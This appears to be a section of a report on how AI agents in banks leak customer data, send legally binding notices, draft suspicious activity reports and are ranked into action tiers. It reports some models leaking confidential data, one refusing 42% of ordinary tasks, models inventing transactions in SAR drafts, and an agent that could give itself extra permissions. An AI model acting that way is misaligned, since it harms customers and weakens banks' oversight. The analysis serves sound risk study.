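Several experiments in 2026 tested for disclosure with no attacker involved. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 125 simulated office tasks, each normally with four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) used ordinary requests involving personal applications, such as sending a colleague a status update. Guo and colleagues tested combinations of a model and a harness on workplace applications, including email and customer databases.

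| Test | Tasks | Systems tested | Tasks with at least one leak, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 125 | 9 | 16% to 51% |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 | 15 | 14% to 98% |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 | 12 | 33% to 94% |

These rates almost certainly overstate how often agents leak data in everyday work. Guo and colleagues reworded instructions to encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. They also withheld the applicable privacy rules from the agents, whereas a bank would presumably provide its own. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that caused leaks, and they treat their rates as a way to rank agents. Fu and colleagues aimed for realistic tasks, but they made half the items sensitive, and the models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Grok-3, are now old. None of the three studies tested an agent at a real bank.

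In the tests by Guo and colleagues, every system completed at least 93% of its tasks, so a bank that chose an agent by completion rate would learn almost nothing about leaks. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one harness and 43.6% in another. When it attempted every task five times in the first harness, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 46%. A bank should therefore test the whole system repeatedly rather than rely on a model's reputation or a single run without leaks.

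How much agents leaked also depended on the type of data. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. A bank's transaction records show where people travel and what they buy, which is the kind of data that agents leaked most.

A model with a low leak rate can also fail to do its job. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate in the test by Fu and colleagues, but conveyed only 53% of the information recipients needed. Goel and Gurevych found that GPT-5.4 leaked on only 19% of tasks, partly because it refused 42% of them. It leaked on 32% of the tasks it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked on 14% of tasks and refused fewer than 2%, so a model can leak less without refusing more.

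Even people are sometimes unsure what should be disclosed. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the items that Guo and colleagues had marked as protected, but one disagreement was over whether a bank manager should know what a withdrawal is for. Bank staff may ask this when they suspect a customer is being scammed.

Goel and Gurevych reduced leaks by instructing three models to name the recipient, and what that recipient could appropriately see, before writing. Leaks among attempted tasks fell from 52% to 16% on average, while the share of tasks in which the agent included everything required rose from 63% to 86%. They also tried a separate model that removed sensitive material from drafts without knowing the task. It reduced leaks across all tasks from 38% to 10%, but deleted so much that only 23% of the messages still contained what the recipient needed. A bank that wants such a filter should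 give it the recipient's identity and request. Neither method stopped every leak, so banks also have good reason to use software outside the model to restrict who can receive a customer's data.

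## Sending notices that bind the bank or the customer

A binding notice can do harm even when it reaches the right person and reveals nothing confidential. If a lender sends a letter demanding full repayment of a mortgage, a borrower who owed $2,000 this month may now owe $300,000, even though sending the letter moved no money.

A notice can have a legal effect that the sender did not intend. A bank may have to honour a fee waiver if it tells a customer it will waive the fee, or may lose the right to refuse a request if it leaves a required sentence out of the refusal. AI agents write fluently, which makes such mistakes harder to spot. An agent that rewrites a stiff legal letter in friendlier language may change its legal effect in a way that a casual reader would not notice.

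### When an agent's message counts as the bank's own

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company must honour a commitment that an employee had no permission to make if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the employee could make it. A branch manager with an office and a business card may therefore bind the bank to a promise that its internal rules forbid.

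The doctrine does not fit software exactly, because the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. That probably makes the bank's position worse, since a message from its instrument counts as the bank's own. Either way, a limit in the agent's permissions does little to protect the bank if the customer cannot see it. A bank that does not want its agent to change loan terms should block it from sending messages that would change them, and tell customers that the agent can't agree to changes.

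Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because software took part, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. The uniform act also lets a customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program undo the result, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The act gives no such right to a company whose own program makes the mistake, so the company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the customer should have noticed the error. A borrower probably can't enforce an unexplained email forgiving a $300,000 mortgage, but probably can enforce one waiving a $40 fee.

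Courts held companies to their computers' output long before language models. In 1972, a US federal appeals court held State Farm to a lapsed car insurance policy that the insurer's computer had renewed. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, made an early ruling on a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked a flight the same day, and the airline later refused the discount.

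Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, reasoning that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

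Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is a modest precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A bank with clear terms might do better. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on, and did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, also ruled on a false statement rather than a promise. It held a business information website responsible after the site's software wrongly published that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets.

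### Refusing credit

A US lender that turns down a credit application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the notice to give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. "Insufficient income" may be specific enough, but a statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards is not. If the lender relied on a credit report, the notice must also name the bureau and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors.

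A notice refusing credit is the easiest of the binding notices to repair. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error in the notice if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it, and requires the lender to correct the error as soon as possible. A missing page would normally qualify, but it is less clear whether a plausible reason invented by a language model would. The bank can also reconsider the refusal and make the loan.

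A corrected notice does not give the applicant back the time they spent acting on the old one. Suppose an agent writes that the bank refused an applicant for having too much card debt, when the actual reason was a short employment history. The applicant may spend two months paying down the cards before reapplying, and then be refused again. Leaving out the credit bureau's name can do more damage, because if a false default on the applicant's record caused the refusal, they may never find it.

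### Promises and waivers

Withdrawing a promise is harder, because the bank may not know whether it still can. In US law a promise usually binds only as part of a bargain, but courts make an exception called promissory estoppel. They may enforce a promise if the bank should have expected the customer to rely on it, the customer did rely on it, and not enforcing it would be unjust.

Suppose an agent mistakenly emails a borrower on Monday that the bank will waive its $4,000 early repayment fee if the borrower repays the loan this month. An employee notices and writes to correct the mistake on Tuesday afternoon. If the borrower has done nothing yet, the bank can probably withdraw the waiver. If the borrower sold investments at a loss on Tuesday morning to raise the money, a court may hold the bank to the waiver, or at least make it cover the loss. The commit point is when the borrower acts,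 which the bank's systems don't record. This can happen quickly; Moffatt booked a flight within hours. The bank should telephone as well as write, and ask what the borrower has already done.

A waiver can also cover a series of payments, as when an agent tells a borrower that paying ten days late is fine. The bank can usually insist on the original date again after giving reasonable notice, but it can't treat the payments it already excused as defaults, so it should not report them to a credit bureau as late.

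New York's highest court applied similar reasoning to mortgages in a 1905 case, which is described in *Freedom Mortgage Corporation v. Engel* on FindLaw. A lender that had called in a loan could withdraw the demand until the borrower acted on it. The borrower in that case had already acted by taking out a new mortgage. The rule has since become much stricter for lenders in New York.

### Calling in a whole mortgage

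Most mortgages let the lender "accelerate" the loan after a missed instalment, which means demanding the entire balance at once, as the New York Court of Appeals' *VanDyke v U.S. Bank* (2025) explains. The borrower then loses the right to pay monthly and may face foreclosure, in which the lender takes the home to recover the debt. Before acceleration, each missed instalment has its own six-year time limit in New York, so an old default does not endanger the lender's claim to the rest of the loan. Once the lender accelerates, it has six years to foreclose on the whole balance.

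Whether a letter starts the time limit for a foreclosure suit can depend on one verb. In May 2014 lawyers for Caliber, a company that collected payments on a mortgage, wrote that Caliber "has elected to accelerate your loan" and put the debt at $328,387.81. In *U.S. Bank Trust N.A. v Barr* (2026), the New York Appellate Division held that this letter had started the time limit, so a foreclosure case begun in October 2022 was more than two years too late. A 2010 letter warned a borrower with a $1 million mortgage that Chase "will accelerate" the loan unless he paid the arrears within 32 days. In *Bank of N.Y. Mellon Trust Co., N.A. v Burns* (2026), the Appellate Division treated this as a statement about the future. The time limit started only with a lawsuit in December 2012, so a second lawsuit in June 2017 was in time. If the 2010 letter had accelerated the loan, the lender's time would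 have run out in 2016.

The courts ask whether the lender clearly and unequivocally demanded immediate payment of the full balance, regardless of what the lender meant or the borrower understood. An agent asked to shorten a default letter could easily turn "we will require the full balance if you do not pay the arrears" into "you must now pay the full balance". The lender might then be unable to avoid the consequences by pointing to its own mistakes. In the West Hempstead case, the plaintiff argued that the letter's sender had not followed the mortgage's procedure, but the court held that this did not stop the limitations period from running.

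Until 2022, a lender in New York could often stop the six-year limitation period by itself. Lower courts accepted that it could revoke an acceleration through an affirmative act within the six years. In 2021 the state's highest court went further in *Engel*, ruling that a lender that voluntarily dropped a foreclosure case also revoked the acceleration, unless it said otherwise at the time. The lender could then call in the loan again and get a fresh six years.

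The legislature considered such restarts an abuse and reversed the ruling in December 2022 with the Foreclosure Abuse Prevention Act. The text it added, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Method of computing periods of limitation generally* (2023), bars any party from unilaterally acting to "waive, postpone, cancel, toll, revive, or reset" the start of the period once it has begun. McCarter's *Analysis and Implications of New York High Court Recent Rulings* explains that another part of the act generally stops a lender from arguing that its earlier foreclosure case never validly accelerated the loan, unless a court dismissed that case on that ground.

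The act also applies to letters that lenders sent years before it existed. In November 2025 the state's highest court upheld this retroactive effect in two cases. According to Goodwin's *New York’s Highest Court Says FAPA Applies Retroactively* (2025), the court reasoned that the lenders had only an expectation that the law would stay the same, and that the six-year limit itself had not changed. New York Appellate Digest's *The Foreclosure Abuse Prevention Act (FAPA) Was Properly Applied Retroactively* (2025) adds that the court thought it rational to protect as many borrowers as possible. The act applies to any case in which a final judgment of foreclosure and sale has not yet been enforced. Goodwin's lawyers expect more litigation because the court did not rule on several other parts of the act.

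The consequences are clearest in the New York Appellate Division's *U.S. Bank, N.A. v Gordon* (2026). A lender accelerated the Gordons' mortgage, which meant it demanded full repayment, by suing in April 2011. It dropped the case in January 2016. That August, eight months before the time limit for suing ran out, the loan's new servicer sent a letter revoking the acceleration. In March 2026 the court held that the letter had no effect on the time limit and dismissed the later foreclosure case, so the lender lost the judgment it had already won. The lender objected that the act had taken away its right to revoke. The court answered that the lender had never fully controlled this right, because it could revoke only if the borrower had not yet acted on the demand.

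These letters all predate AI agents based on language models, but *Gordon* poses a problem for any bank that labels its agents' actions as reversible or irreversible. A label that was right when the agent sent a letter may be wrong by the time the bank wants to withdraw the letter.

A borrower can still help the lender restart the limitations period. According to the New York State Senate's *Promises and waivers affecting the time limited for action* (2023), a borrower's signed, written promise to pay the mortgage restarts it. In the New York Appellate Division's *U.S. Bank Trust N.A. v Chambers* (2025), a loan modification agreement and the borrower's later payments restarted it. This remedy is realistic because borrowers often want a modification that lets them keep the home. But it needs the borrower's consent, which puts it beyond the commit point.

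A lender that sends an acceleration letter by mistake does not lose the mortgage straight away, because it still has six years to sue. Caliber did sue in time, in 2016, but then dropped the case. The danger is that nobody at the bank will know the letter has started the six-year period, especially if the bank then sells the loan. Sending the letter on paper helps a little, because staff have a few hours to pull it from the mailroom. Banks usually mail default and acceleration notices on a borrower's main home because E-SIGN's general approval of electronic records does not cover them.

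### Refusing documents under a letter of credit

A bank can lose its rights under a letter of credit within days. The letter is the bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as an invoice and proof of shipment. Sellers use letters of credit when they do not trust a distant buyer to pay. The bank examines only the documents, not the goods.

Many letters of credit adopt a rulebook from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation. Under the ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600, the bank has five banking days after the day of presentation to decide whether the documents comply. If it refuses them, article 16 requires a single notice that contains:

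- a statement that the bank is refusing to pay;
- every discrepancy on which it relies;
- what it is doing with the documents, such as holding or returning them.

The notice must go out by the close of the fifth banking day. A bank that breaks any of these rules can no longer claim that the documents were defective. It may ask the buyer to accept the defects, but asking does not extend the deadline.

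In an invented example, a London bank issued a $2 million letter of credit that required the seller to ship the goods by 15 October 2026.

| Date | Event | The bank's position |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November | The seller's documents reach the bank | The five days start on Tuesday |
| Thursday 5 November | The bank's AI agent finds that the goods shipped on 20 October | The bank may refuse to pay |
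| Friday 6 November | The agent messages the seller's bank, describes the late shipment and asks for comments | The message leaves out the refusal and the plan for the documents |
| Monday 9 November, close of business | Nobody has sent anything more | The bank owes $2 million |
| Tuesday 10 November | A supervisor sends a complete notice | The notice is too late |

The agent's message was polite, prompt and correct about the defect. It also would have needed no approval under the earlier sample matrix, because it had no amount attached.

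An ICC expert panel decided a real dispute on nearly the same facts. The bank had sent a message listing eight discrepancies, five of them valid, within five banking days. But it did not state that it was refusing the documents or what it would do with them, and the panel concluded that it had to pay. The bank had also used a free-text message type on SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, instead of the type designed for refusals. A bank could prevent much of this by letting its agent send refusals only through a form with compulsory fields.

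Sending a second notice may not fix a defective first one. In another case, over a letter of credit for up to $45 million of crude oil, the bank sent a refusal on 29 September 2015 without stating what would happen to the documents. The next day it sent a fuller notice stating that it was returning them. The ICC panel disregarded the second notice because the rules allow only one for each presentation. It left the bank's allegation of fraud and a related lawsuit to the courts, whose orders can override UCP 600.

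In the invented example, a supervisor who noticed the problem on Monday morning would have a better argument than the bank had in the crude oil case. There, the panel accepted the first message as a refusal because the bank had marked it to be treated as one. Friday's message did not refuse anything, so the supervisor could claim that Monday's notice was the first and only refusal. The supervisor should try this argument, but the bank could not be sure of winning.

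The bank may end up losing less than $2 million. The buyer may still want the goods, so the bank might recover the money from them, though the buyer can object that the documents did not comply. If the shipping documents give the bank control of the cargo, it can also sell the cargo. A sale for $1.5 million would leave a loss of $500,000 before costs.

A valid refusal also commits the bank to handling the documents the way it said it would, according to an English appeal ruling reported in Mondaq's *Credit Where Credit's Due* (2011). If the agent writes that the bank is returning the documents, someone must still send them after the agent closes the task.

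### Missed deadlines and silence

The London bank would owe the same $2 million if its agent had sent nothing, or if the agent had drafted a perfect notice on Friday and the draft had sat in an approver's queue until Tuesday. The bank loses its right to refuse if the draft is held past the close of business on Monday, even though holding a message for a person to check is normally the cautious choice. Waiting costs almost nothing before that deadline but up to $2 million once it passes, so the approver needs to see the deadline next to the draft.

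Delay matters less for some other notices. A late adverse action notice breaks the law but still tells the applicant why the bank refused, and a late notice of account closure usually only postpones the closure. Delay in correcting a mistaken promise is dangerous from the first hour, because it gives the customer more time to act on the promise. After sending a letter that accelerates a mortgage, the bank can stay silent for years before it loses anything, and by then everyone who remembers the letter may have left the bank.

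The bank can't count on the other side's silence in the same way. If an agent mistakenly issues an amendment raising the $2 million credit to $3 million, UCP 600 binds the bank immediately. The seller does not have to reply, and can accept weeks later by presenting documents that fit the new terms. If the agent instead proposes a reduction to $1 million that will take effect unless the seller objects within ten days, that condition has no effect under the rules, and the bank still owes up to $2 million until the seller agrees.

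## Filing reports with the authorities

A US bank that suspects a crime must often file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and keep the report secret from the customer. The bank has to meet a deadline, as it does when it refuses documents under a letter of credit. But unlike a seller whose documents the bank wrongly refuses, a customer whom the bank wrongly reports may never know to complain.

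### From alert to report

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Tuesday and $9,800 on Thursday. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and breaking up a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert, and an investigator reviews the account's history. The restaurant may just take in about that much on a good day. If no innocent explanation fits, the investigator writes a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. A compliance officer decides whether to file a report and, if so, the bank submits it electronically.

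The thresholds for national banks are in eCFR's *§ 21.11 Suspicious Activity Report*, the government's online copy of the regulation:

| What the bank suspects | Amount at which it must file |
|---|---|
| A crime by one of its own directors, employees or other insiders | Any |
| Another crime against or through the bank, with a possible suspect | $5,000 |
| Another crime against or through the bank, with no suspect | $25,000 |
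| Money laundering or evasion of the reporting laws | $5,000 |

These amounts determine whether the bank has to file, but not who should approve the report, because a false accusation about $6,000 could harm the customer as much as one about $600,000.

The bank has 30 days to file from when it first detects facts that may justify a report, or 60 days if it has no suspect. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement and its regulator immediately. Under the federal examiners' manual, an alert alone does not start this period, because someone has to review it first. An agent may finish that review within minutes, so a bank would be prudent to count from the agent's finding rather than from the day a person opens the case.

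After filing, the bank tells its board and keeps the report and the evidence for five years. It may also report again if the activity continues. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators published answers to common questions about this. A bank that follows FinCEN's suggested timetable files its first report on day 30 and a follow-up by day 150, covering the 90 days after the first report. The answers changed no rules, but they corrected several habits:

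- Deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. The bank must have some reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rules.
- A bank need not carry out a separate review of a customer after each report.
- A bank need not document a decision not to file.

According to ABA Banking Journal, an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told bankers they did not have to search manually for activity their automated system had not flagged.

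The thresholds may change. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the $5,000 threshold to $10,000 and the cash-report threshold to $30,000. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*, reported in July that Treasury officials might raise the thresholds, although their pending rule proposal did not. By September the Treasury was also considering how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A bank should store these figures in ordinary software that it can update, since a language model may keep using the old ones it learned in training.

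### Secrecy and protection from lawsuits

Nobody at the bank may disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or any information that would reveal its existence. If a litigant subpoenas one, the bank must refuse and inform both its regulator and FinCEN. This confidentiality rule does not cover the underlying transactions and documents.

Many banks had become so cautious that they told customers almost nothing. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the bank regulators in September, clarifies what banks can say. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a bank can tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud, and can ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money.

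An agent could therefore ask the restaurant owner about the deposits before anyone files a report, which gives the bank a chance to catch a mistake while it can still correct it. The agent may tell a customer "We have paused this payment because it looks like fraud", but saying "we have had to report this payment" breaks the law. The safest arrangement is to give agents that write to customers no access to suspicious activity reports.

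The law also protects banks from liability to the people they report. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico reported Palmer Paxton Stoutt for suspected cheque fraud, and the authorities arrested him, but prosecutors later dropped the charges. He sued the bank, and in 2003 a federal appeals court held that it was immune. Courts disagree about whether a bank must have acted in good faith to be immune, but a customer who does learn of a false report will usually recover nothing.

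### What an amended report can fix

The commit point is when the bank submits the form, since staff can delete a draft before then. After submission, the bank can file an amended report, which repeats the whole form with corrections and refers to the original. This works well for a mistyped account number or a missing address. The form has boxes for initial, corrected, continuing and joint reports, but no box for withdrawing a report.

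A bank that decides the restaurant owner did nothing wrong can say so in an amended report. This compensates for the original report but doesn't reverse it, because an investigator may already have read the original and acted on it. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies have access to the bureau's search tool. These agencies and the federal partners that have built the data into their own systems ran more than 63.9 million searches that year. An agency that copies a report into its own case file may never look for the amendment.

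Customers find many of the errors on credit reports, but they can't do the same for suspicious activity reports (SARs), which are exempt from freedom of information requests. The bank therefore has to look for its own mistakes. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the OCC considered one bank's plan to review a sample of automated reports after filing and amend any with deficiencies. The reviewers would look for missing information. To catch false reports, a bank would also have to check whether each customer should have been reported at all.

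An AI agent's mistakes in other filings are much easier to correct than a false accusation. A currency transaction report, which banks file for cash transactions above $10,000, only records facts such as the amount, the date and the people involved, so an amended version repairs most errors almost completely. Banks also send their regulators regular returns on their capital and loans, and they routinely resubmit these when they find a mistake. But resubmitting does not always prevent a penalty. In 2019 the Bank of England's supervisory arm fined Citigroup's UK businesses £43.9 million over persistently inaccurate returns.

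### Asking for consent in the UK

UK banks also send SARs, to the National Crime Agency (NCA), but a UK report can stop a transaction. A bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime may commit an offence by making it. To protect itself, it can ask the NCA for consent, formally called a defence against money laundering, and wait for a reply before paying.

The NCA has seven working days to answer, starting the day after the request, and silence counts as consent. If it refuses within that time, the bank must wait another 31 days, during which the authorities can seek a court order to freeze the money. A court can extend the 31-day period in steps, by up to 186 days in total.

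Suppose an agent wrongly flags a customer's house deposit and the bank asks for consent on Monday 2 November 2026. The customer is due to complete the purchase on Friday 6 November.

| Outcome | When the bank can pay |
|---|---|
| The NCA consents early | The same day |
| The NCA does not reply | Thursday 12 November |
| The NCA refuses on 11 November and takes no further action | Saturday 12 December |

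The customer misses the completion date even if the NCA never replies. The bank usually can't explain the delay, because warning someone about a report can be a crime. If the bank discovers its mistake in the meantime, it no longer suspects anything, so it can probably make the payment, though it would be wise to tell the NCA first. In the US, filing a SAR does not in itself stop a payment or require the bank to freeze the account.

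The harm can be far larger than a lost house. HSBC's private bank delayed transfers by Jayesh Shah in 2006 and 2007 while it sought consent from the authorities. Shah sued, claiming that Zimbabwean authorities had learned of the suspicion and frozen his assets there, and that he had lost more than $300 million. HSBC won in 2012, but had to prove at trial that its staff had genuinely suspected him. If an AI agent made such a request alone, the bank might find it hard to identify who had suspected the customer.

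### Too many reports and too few

FinCEN counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) from US firms in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a total of only 4.1 million for the 2025 calendar year, including about 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. The different reporting years do not seem enough to explain the gap between the two totals.

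Nobody has published how many of these reports investigators use. FinCEN instead counts how many investigations involved the reports, which makes the system appear very useful. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service searched the data in 94% of its cases, and about one in ten of its new investigations began with a SAR. In five FBI programmes, between 15% and 48% of active investigations had links to SARs or currency reports.

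However, the subjects of those five FBI programmes appeared in only about 20,000 SARs from the 2025 fiscal year, or 0.4% of the total. This figure understates how much SARs are used, since it leaves out other agencies and a report may prove valuable years later. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that law enforcement typically followed up on about 4% of their SARs. Reports help many investigations, but most reports probably don't help any.

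Banks still have reason to file too many reports, because a false report rarely harms the bank, while a missing one can contribute to a fine. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million for wilful violations of the reporting law, according to Morrison Foerster. Regulators are trying to ease the pressure. In an April 2026 proposal, they accept that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and would generally reserve serious action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Investigators' limited time has also restrained filing, and agents may remove that limit.

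An invented example shows the trade-off. An agent reviews 10,000 alerts, of which 500 involve crimes the bank should report.

| Agent's setting | Crimes reported | Innocent customers reported | Crimes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 80% of crimes and 2% of innocent customers | 400 | 190 | 100 |
| Loose: flags 95% of crimes and 10% of innocent customers | 475 | 950 | 25 |

The loose setting catches 75 more crimes but reports 760 more innocent people, about ten for each extra crime. A person who reads the drafts before filing can remove many of the false reports, so a loose agent with a careful reviewer may do better than either setting alone. But the reviewer sees only the 1,425 drafts, and the 25 missed crimes are among the 8,575 alerts the agent closed. A random sample of 100 closed alerts would probably contain none of them. Reviewers should therefore mostly check the closed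 alerts that the agent came closest to reporting, and take a smaller random sample to catch faults that affect many cases.

The bank can reopen a wrongly closed alert and file late. This gives the authorities the information but does not undo the missed deadline or bring back money that has since left the country. The bank can only do this if it knows why the agent closed the alert. FinCEN's answer that banks need not document such decisions makes sense for a busy human investigator, who would have to write the explanation by hand. But an agent can record its reasons with almost no effort, and without them staff could not trace a shared fault through thousands of closed cases.

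### How well AI drafts the reports

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first tried giving raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The draft reports were coherent in simple cases, but in complicated ones the models invented interactions and transactions, even when instructed not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. These models are now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about how often current ones invent facts.

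The team then split the work among specialised agents. Some identify the type of crime and analyse the transactions, another writes the narrative, and another checks its amounts, dates and names against the original data. A separate layer masks personal details before text goes to an outside model. An investigator edits the result and makes the final decision.

Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts, on average, 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper divides these scores by 5 to get 70% and 61%, and presents the 61% as time saved. By the same arithmetic, the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 5, would count as a 20% saving. The investigators evidently found the drafts somewhat useful, but the study did not time their work. There is time to save, since FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes.

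Fixed templates, like language models, can introduce false statements. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that drafted parts of SAR narratives from a fixed template. When an alert rested on a general indicator rather than particular payments, the template still wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The developers added separate wording for such alerts. An investigator would probably have noticed the zero, but a language model asked to polish the draft might have dropped it and kept the reference to "related payments", which would be much harder to spot.

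A draft can also contain faulty reasoning even when every figure is correct. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for detecting money mules, people who pass on stolen money through their accounts. A language model writes up the warning signs and an analyst decides each case. One narrative included the useful fact that a customer had received money from 97 different people in 180 days. Another included the claim that a recently opened account "could indicate a sudden increase in account activity", which does not follow. Analysts confirmed the suspicion in both cases, but the cases were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often the model is wrong.

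Software can check a narrative's figures against the bank's records, and a bank could require each factual sentence to cite a transaction. Neither check tests whether the conduct was suspicious, so a narrative about the restaurant owner's three deposits would pass both.

### Who presses the file button

In these drafting systems, a person decides what happens to the model's text. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025), a review of the field, likewise states that drafts still need human review before submission.

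US rules do not always require this. In its 2019 letter, the OCC told an unnamed bank that it could file SARs about structuring on the strength of an automated alert, with no manual investigation and a narrative written by software. The permission depended on safeguards that the bank had proposed. A person would investigate if:

- the alert involved anything besides structuring;
- the bank had reported the customer before;
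- the customer had also made certain high-risk transfers around the same time;
- another alert followed within 90 days;
- law enforcement asked for the underlying data.

The OCC reasoned that software can recognise possible structuring fairly easily from the size and timing of deposits. Other suspicions call for more judgement. When a transaction merely looks unusual for the customer, for example, the regulation requires the bank to examine the available facts before concluding that it has no reasonable explanation.

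The letter is still relevant, because FinCEN states in its 2025 answers that nothing in them should be read to conflict with it, but the two fit together awkwardly. Under the answers, deposits near $10,000 are not enough to require a report, while under the letter, a series of them close together may give an objective reason for suspicion. A bank could therefore lawfully automate reports that it did not need to file, and the restaurant owner could be named in one without anyone asking about the takings. The OCC stated a worry that automation would leave crimes unreported, rather than that software would report innocent people.

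The permission covered only software applying set rules to US consumer accounts, not a language model weighing evidence. The OCC expressly took no position on whether automated reports would qualify for banks' legal protection from lawsuits, and left that question to FinCEN. A bank that removed the human reviewer to save money might therefore take on a new liability.

The UK comes closer to requiring that a person decide whether to report. Its money laundering regulations require a bank to appoint an individual, the nominated officer, who must consider internal reports and determine whether they give rise to suspicion. An agent can gather the evidence and software can transmit the form, but the decision belongs to that officer. The EU's new money laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention when a bank uses automation to refuse or end a customer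 relationship, but not when it uses automation to file a report.

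## How banks and standard-setters rank agent actions

The law specifies who must decide on a few actions, such as reporting suspected money laundering in the UK. For most others, a bank has to set its own action tiers, which are ranks that determine how much autonomy an agent has over each type of action and what approval it needs. A bank might let an agent replace lost cards on its own but require a person's approval before the agent closes an account.

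### Twelve classes of action

The most detailed public ranking is in the September 2026 working draft by Hsu and colleagues, which sorts everything an agent can do into twelve classes.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, draft filings | Fully reversible |
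| A4 Recommend | Suggest an outcome, escalate | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, customer records | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, contact a third party | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
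| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious activity and currency reports | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent, grant it credentials | Adds to other risks |

The numbers are not a strict order of reversibility, since a hold (A8) is easier to undo than a message to a customer (A7). A11 and A12 come last because they expand what agents can do next. For example, an agent that can change permissions could give itself permission to file reports.

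A bank using the scheme lists the action classes an agent may and may not use. The hypothetical anti-money-laundering agent described earlier may use only A1 to A4, and an analyst approves every outcome. The agent fails its assessment if it attempts to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, even if software blocks the attempt. It also fails if it invents a fact in a narrative. Good results elsewhere cannot make up for either failure. The assessment covers only structuring and the rapid movement of funds, and it lapses after a month or when the bank materially changes the model, the tools or the controls.

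### Actions that fall between the classes

Credit bureau reporting has no class of its own. Suppose an agent changes a status code in the servicing system, and another program sends the code to the bureaus at the end of the month. One bank could classify the change as an internal write (A5), which is reversible, while another could classify it as contact with a third party (A7), which is hard to reverse. Either choice would be reasonable, but the customer's risk is the same at both banks.

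Account closure has no named class either. It could be an internal commitment (A6) or a bounded transaction (A8), but neither label shows that the old account number may be permanently lost. Hsu and colleagues expect disagreements about their classes and propose checking for them by having different reviewers classify the same agents. Banks would probably agree more often if they classified each tool call by the last effect it triggers, even when a different program carries it out.

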